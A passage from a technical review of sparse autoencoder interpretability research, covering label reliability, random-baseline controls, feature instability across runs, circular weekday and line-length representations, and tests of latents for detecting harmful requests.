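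They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. They tested each latent on only ten passages, so chance may explain some of the 82. A latent that fires on 70 percent of suitable texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15 percent of the time, but on two or fewer only about 0.2 percent of the time. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 23.

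The new passages might have failed to activate a latent because they didn't resemble the originals. To check, human annotators compared 62 of the failed passages with passages that did activate the latent, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79 percent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of real activating passages.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, and the decline remained after the researchers controlled for firing frequency. Absorption is one likely reason, since it stops general latents from firing on some inputs that fit them. But Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, also became less sensitive as they grew.

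Among the latents tested, firing frequency had almost no correlation with sensitivity (−0.06). This is weak evidence about very rare latents, because Tian and colleagues tested only latents with at least 15 activating passages in a sample of 2 million tokens. They also left out latents that stopped firing on shortened passages. Together, the two rules excluded 79 percent of latents in the largest dictionaries.

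### One label for many latents

A label can be accurate but too general to distinguish a latent from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 latents in two language models. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The most common label, "plural nouns", was used for 101 latents.

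Identifying one latent among 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information. On average, a label provided 6.65 bits and left 2.85, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents. The labels averaged three words, and the detail they left out was often in the researchers' notes. For example, some latents labeled "plural nouns" fired mainly in algebra or in scientific text.

Some of this sharing is harmless. The 101 latents come from 18 different places in the two models, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers. That explanation works less well for latents from the same place, such as the ten labelled "she". The collection came from a study of how models process particular kinds of text, and many of its labels concern grammar, so the rate of sharing in a random sample of latents could be quite different.

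Automated scores don't drop when latents share a label, because each score depends only on one latent's label and the passages where that latent fires. McCann proposes a test that compares latents with similar firing patterns. A judge sees one latent's label and two texts, one that activates only that latent and one that activates only the other latent in the comparison. If the label is "plural nouns" and both texts contain plural nouns, the judge can only guess which text activates the labelled latent. McCann has not yet run this test on a dictionary.

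### Dictionaries with random parts

The random directions in BERT raise the separate question of whether a readable latent reflects anything the network or the autoencoder learned. Korznikov and colleagues, who found in a synthetic experiment that most autoencoders missed most features, also tested this on real language models. They trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values and compared them with fully trained ones. If a test measures how well an autoencoder has learned the network's features, the partly random ones should do much worse on it.

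There were three controls:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training can adjust only when each latent fires and how strongly.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions. Training can move each one, but must keep its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or higher.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each latent. Training can adjust only the latent's threshold and its direction in the decoder.

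The researchers report 0.87 for their controls and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders on automated interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. They also used sparse probing with a single latent for each property. In an editing test, they replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 latents:

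| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

None of the three controls came close to the fully trained autoencoders on every test. The frozen decoder was the best control on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder was the best on editing. Across two models and several types of autoencoder, the fully trained versions explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore helps, but less than one would expect if these tests mainly measured whether an autoencoder had found the right features.

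The controls also differ in how much they allow an autoencoder to learn. The soft-frozen decoder came closest on interpretability, with 0.88, but its encoder was free to learn which passages should activate each latent. Its decoder directions could also change, as long as each kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to the starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31, and the scores fell only slightly, to 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

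The frozen encoder is the strictest test of labels because its latents respond to random directions. Only about 30 percent of them scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so most readable labels do depend on learning when latents should fire. Those 30 percent may be readable for the same reason that patterns appeared in BERT. The average latent fires on only about 0.2 percent of tokens, those furthest along its random direction, and these tokens can resemble one another.

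Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They suggest that large dictionaries do well on probing partly because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given property by chance.

### Readable latents from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size. In another, they used the model as it was before training. They then trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the activations and had a language model label 100 latents from each.

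The interpretability scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest. As a control, the researchers also replaced each token's usual vector in a trained network with fresh random numbers, so that the same token had a different vector every time. Scores fell almost to chance. The readable latents therefore depended more on consistent input than on trained weights.

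This result has a simple explanation, which is that the text is already sparse. Most words are absent from most passages, and even an untrained network represents each word in a consistent way. If an input vector is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix changes the directions but leaves the same few features active:

$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z$$

Here *z* is the sparse list of feature values, the columns of *D* are the feature directions, and *W* is the random matrix. An autoencoder trained on *Wx* can still find a latent for a particular word. The label will correctly describe the input, but the network has only passed that input on without learning anything about it.

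The full networks also contain steps other than matrix multiplication. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs are Gaussian noise. They leave open how much of the effect comes from the text and how much from the network's structure.

A measure of how many different tokens activate each latent did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, while in random networks they mostly still responded to one or a few. A latent that responds to a single token is rarely active and very easy to label, so it can get an excellent score in either kind of network.

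Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. They suggest that words line up with rare concepts in a way that board-game moves may not. If so, autoencoders should find readable latents in untrained networks mainly when the data is made of units, such as words, that already line up with rare concepts.

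### Latents that change between training runs

If an autoencoder finds the features that a network uses, a second one trained on the same data should find the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their latents between runs. TopK autoencoders varied more than those with the usual sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

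The other 70 percent of latents could still be correct despite the low overlap. If a network had far more real features than a dictionary could hold, and each run found a random 30 percent of them, about 30 percent of the latents in one run would reappear in the next, even though every latent was correct. The runs could also represent the same information with different axes, as they do for dense latents.

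In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and responded mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text. However, the researchers found evidence that these unstable latents belonged to small subspaces that did reappear, which different runs divided along different axes. A rare latent with an obvious label, such as a particular spelling, may therefore be one of the least reproducible parts of a dictionary.

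The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. It counts a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both have a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same reference latent. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the percentage of shared latents rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 17 percent with 25 million and 29 percent with 50 million.

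Interpretability scores did not rise in this way, and in several settings they were higher with less data. In another comparison, Ghosh and colleagues chose training examples to be as different from each other as possible instead of at random. Interpretability improved in 79 percent of matched comparisons, while reconstruction generally got worse. A researcher who relied on interpretability scores would have little reason to notice that the dictionaries contained different latents.

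### Evidence that the network learned a feature

The most direct test of a label is to change the latent and check whether the model's output changes as the label predicts. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled a model's weights, for example, descriptions of the latents still predicted when the latents fired but no longer predicted their effects on the output.

An intervention also needs a control, because a soft-frozen dictionary, which is partly random, did as well as a fully trained one on the editing test. In that test, researchers train a selector to choose which latent values to replace, so a large dictionary can succeed by combining many latents that mean little individually. A stricter test would use a latent's label to predict the effect of changing that latent alone, make the change, and repeat the procedure with a partly random dictionary.

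Some activation patterns are also hard to explain by the text alone. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, responded to the same sentence in several languages. These versions share few tokens, and nothing in an untrained network would make the vectors for their words similar. By contrast, a latent that fires on every occurrence of "span" could come from a trained or an untrained network.

Testing one latent at a time can still miss a feature that the network uses. If a network uses a small subspace and each training run divides it differently, removing a single latent may have little effect because the other latents still carry much of the information. Researchers would have to intervene on the whole subspace to test the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues describe.

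## Days of the week, harmful intent and concepts that are not single features

A group of latents can carry a meaning that none of its members has alone. The best-studied example is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle in calendar order. A dictionary can have an entry for each day, but the entries alone don't show their order. Google DeepMind researchers tested the dictionary analogy differently, by starting with a concept that matters in practice, whether a user intends harm, and checking whether a few latents were enough to detect it.

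### The weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They count a two-dimensional feature as genuine only if no choice of axes splits it into two simpler features that are either independent or never active together. If a model stored the latitude and longitude of places and the two were independent, they would count as two features. A circle can't be split this way, because each coordinate depends on the other and both are nonzero at most points.

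The researchers used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle in one group, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. In Mistral, days and months also formed circles. An automatic version of the researchers' definition ranked the GPT-2 groups for days, months and years 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret, and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

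Researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

The researchers then changed how Mistral and Llama represented the day. They fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's token to a point on a circle. Then they moved that point, for example from Monday to Friday, and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a Friday prompt. When they tried points off the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

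In layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane that the autoencoder had found also raised the new answer's score above the original answer's, by 2.0 points compared with 2.6 for a circle fitted directly to that layer. In layer 6, the same plane still produced a lead of 2.3 points, while the circle fitted to layer 8 had almost no effect.

### What the model does with the circle

These interventions show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they find the answer by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

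Copying the part of the activations that holds the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months often made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction often made it answer an addition problem with the sum from the calendar question, or with that sum plus 100. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They work with circles that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 or 12.

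The space between neighbouring days may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a day moved Mistral's activations towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

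Gupta and colleagues also moved the model's representation of the day halfway towards a neighbouring day and measured the hour the model predicted for an event. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. Weekdays have only seven values, so this may not hold for continuous properties such as colour.

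### Why a dictionary divides the circle

If the model has seven states, seven latents can name them all. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn one latent per day even if the space between them did have a meaning, because the sparsity penalty favours it. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one. An autoencoder that uses two perpendicular axes needs four latents, because latents can't be negative. Both dictionaries below rebuild every day exactly:

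| Dictionary | Latents | Average number active per day | Average sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes | 4 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| One latent per day | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The second dictionary is sparser, and its latents are active less often and are easier to name. The order of the days appears only in the angles between the latents' directions, so someone who reads only the labels sees seven unrelated items. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two apart −0.22 and days three apart −0.90.

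In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found latents for individual days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B with several types of autoencoder. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired on one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. Usually many overlapping latents covered one curve, so the division was messier than in the calculation above. Separate training runs may also divide the same curve in different places.

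To see the curve, a researcher therefore has to work out which latents belong together. In a test with latents for days, colours and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping latents by similar decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly. Grouping them by how often they fire together or exclude each other separated the three groups much better.

### How a model tracks the length of a line

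In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a curve with many more positions. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each line length from 1 to 150 characters. The averages follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. Ten latents cover the curve. For example, one fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the line's current length more precisely. A label such as "35 to 55 characters" is correct, but knowing only that the latent is active loses most of this precision.

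To check that the model uses the curve, researchers replaced the average for the true length with the average for another length, within those six dimensions only. This changed whether the model started a new line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

If the model stored the length along a single direction, it would need either very large activations for long lines or very small steps between neighbouring lengths to keep 150 values distinguishable. A curve keeps the values apart at similar activation sizes. Parts of the model also rotate the curve to compare the current length with the line width and detect that the end of the line is near. A linear probe still explains 98.5 percent of the variance in length, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the model stores a property along a single direction.

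A single curve can replace many latents and their interactions in the explanation, so Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of following them a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models, along with latents that fire at particular positions in a line. The automatic labels for these latents often sounded plausible but missed the role of position. This is unsurprising, because nothing in a few example passages would prompt a language model to count characters.

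### What each type of autoencoder assumes

An autoencoder's type also affects which concepts it can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses the region of activation space in which a latent fires. In autoencoders that use ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a boundary can separate one day of the week from the other six. But if three concepts differ only in how far they extend along the same direction, no flat boundary can isolate the middle one.

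In a TopK autoencoder, the region where a latent is active also depends on the values of the other latents. This lets TopK separate some concepts that a flat boundary can't, as long as they lie at different angles. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for some concepts than for others. Hindupur and colleagues built a new type of autoencoder, SpaDE, to handle both problems, and report that it finds concepts the others miss.

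Fixing the number of active latents also conflicts with the idea that a network's state is a list you can add entries to. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents without turning off those for "shovel". A TopK autoencoder that already has *K* active latents can add a new one only by dropping another. Sufficiently wide autoencoders of other types came close to the expected behaviour on artificial data, but on language models the changes in active latents often didn't match people's judgements of how much the concept had changed.

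### Detecting harmful requests

In their March 2025 post, which also examined dense latents, Smith and colleagues tested whether latents could detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model. They expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger, violence and the typical wording of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). If an autoencoder had a latent for each of these, a classifier using only a few latents should select those latents and then work on new kinds of request, while a classifier using the full activation vector might also learn accidental differences between the training examples.

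The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training examples. Harmful requests came from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and still labeled these "harmful", even if the jailbreak worked. They also made harmless examples that looked harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contained. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises, such as asking for synonyms of the key words.

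AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and over 0.999 on the new kinds of request. A single latent couldn't fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap.

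On familiar requests, linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations had an AUC only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on new requests the gap was 0.04 to 0.05. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered mostly outside the training distribution.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and suspect more than one applies. The autoencoder may have learned the basic concepts imperfectly or missed some of them. It may also have latents for accidental differences between the datasets, and nothing makes a small classifier use the right latents instead. Finally, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail the test.

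A small calculation shows how this last explanation could work. Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones in 100 independent signs, each normally distributed and stronger in harmful requests by half a standard deviation. A classifier that adds up *m* of the signs has an AUC of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One sign gives 0.64, 20 give 0.94 and all 100 give 0.9998. A linear probe could thus be almost perfect even though the network has no single feature for harmful intent and the dictionary has a correct latent for every sign. This alone wouldn't explain why small sets of latents did so much better on familiar requests than on new ones. For that, some of the chosen latents would probably have to track accidental differences.

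### Results on 113 datasets

A single task could be unusually bad for sparse autoencoders, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers based on latents with standard ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. As a practitioner might, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then applied it to test data. Adding the latent-based classifiers to the available methods slightly lowered average performance. It also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other.

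Latents also generalised worse on most of eight tasks with altered test data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent was labelled "mentions of living rooms" and had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. It fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. This latent is easy to name for the same reasons as other rare features, but its label is too broad because it also covers mentions in French.

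How well latents do also depends on the strength of the method they are compared with. An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for latents when it took each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, latents outperformed standard classifiers on about 20 percent of datasets, compared with 2 percent when they used only the last token. But the standard classifiers were still limited to the last token. When those classifiers could also combine information from all tokens, latents outperformed them on about 9 percent of datasets.

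Latents did help with wrongly labelled data. One dataset marks sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a latent for ungrammatical text often fired on sentences marked as grammatical. Many of these did contain errors. About a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. This one latent was considerably more accurate on the wrongly labelled sentences than an ordinary classifier trained on the original labels, probably because the autoencoder wasn't trained on those labels and so couldn't learn their mistakes. Both were about equally accurate overall against the corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

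### The network's concept and the labellers' concept

The grammar example shows that a latent can disagree with labels because the labels are wrong. With harmful intent, the two can disagree without either being wrong, because people decide what counts as harmful and the network may have no matching concept. Smith and colleagues consider the possibility that the autoencoder worked as intended, while the linear probe combined many concepts to reproduce the labellers' category.

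Bolik and colleagues provide some evidence that latents reflect how the network represents categories rather than how people do. They ranked the members of categories such as "bird" by how many active latents each member shares with the category, and compared the rankings with people's judgements of how typical each member is. For most categories, the two were essentially uncorrelated. The overlaps agreed more closely with similarities computed directly from the model's activations. But those similarities didn't match people's judgements well either, so the mismatch isn't specific to autoencoders.

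This reply has limits. Smith and colleagues note that if harmful intent were only a vague category in the labellers' minds, it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalise so well to new datasets and jailbreaks. Even a tool that accurately lists the network's concepts may be of little use for detecting harmful requests. The DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and similar ones from other groups.

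### Exploring unknown properties

Peng and colleagues argue that these experiments test sparse autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. If researchers already know which concept they want, they can collect examples and train a classifier on the full activations. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from, so latents start at a disadvantage. But researchers can't train a classifier for a property they haven't thought of. To learn which properties of a headline attract clicks, for example, they can check which of the thousands of candidates in a dictionary predict clicks.

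In the DeepMind experiment, for example, the researchers found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests was active on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to treat questions as safe. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the reported results understate what the latents contributed.

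Ordinary classifiers can also lead to such discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran a classifier for the same task on millions of tokens of other text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw in the dataset. However, such a classifier needs labelled examples and gives only one direction to inspect, while latents can separate several influences.

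In the line-length study, Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the model with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They later realised that they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They learned from the latents that the model tracks the two separately, and could then map the curves with ordinary probes and averages.
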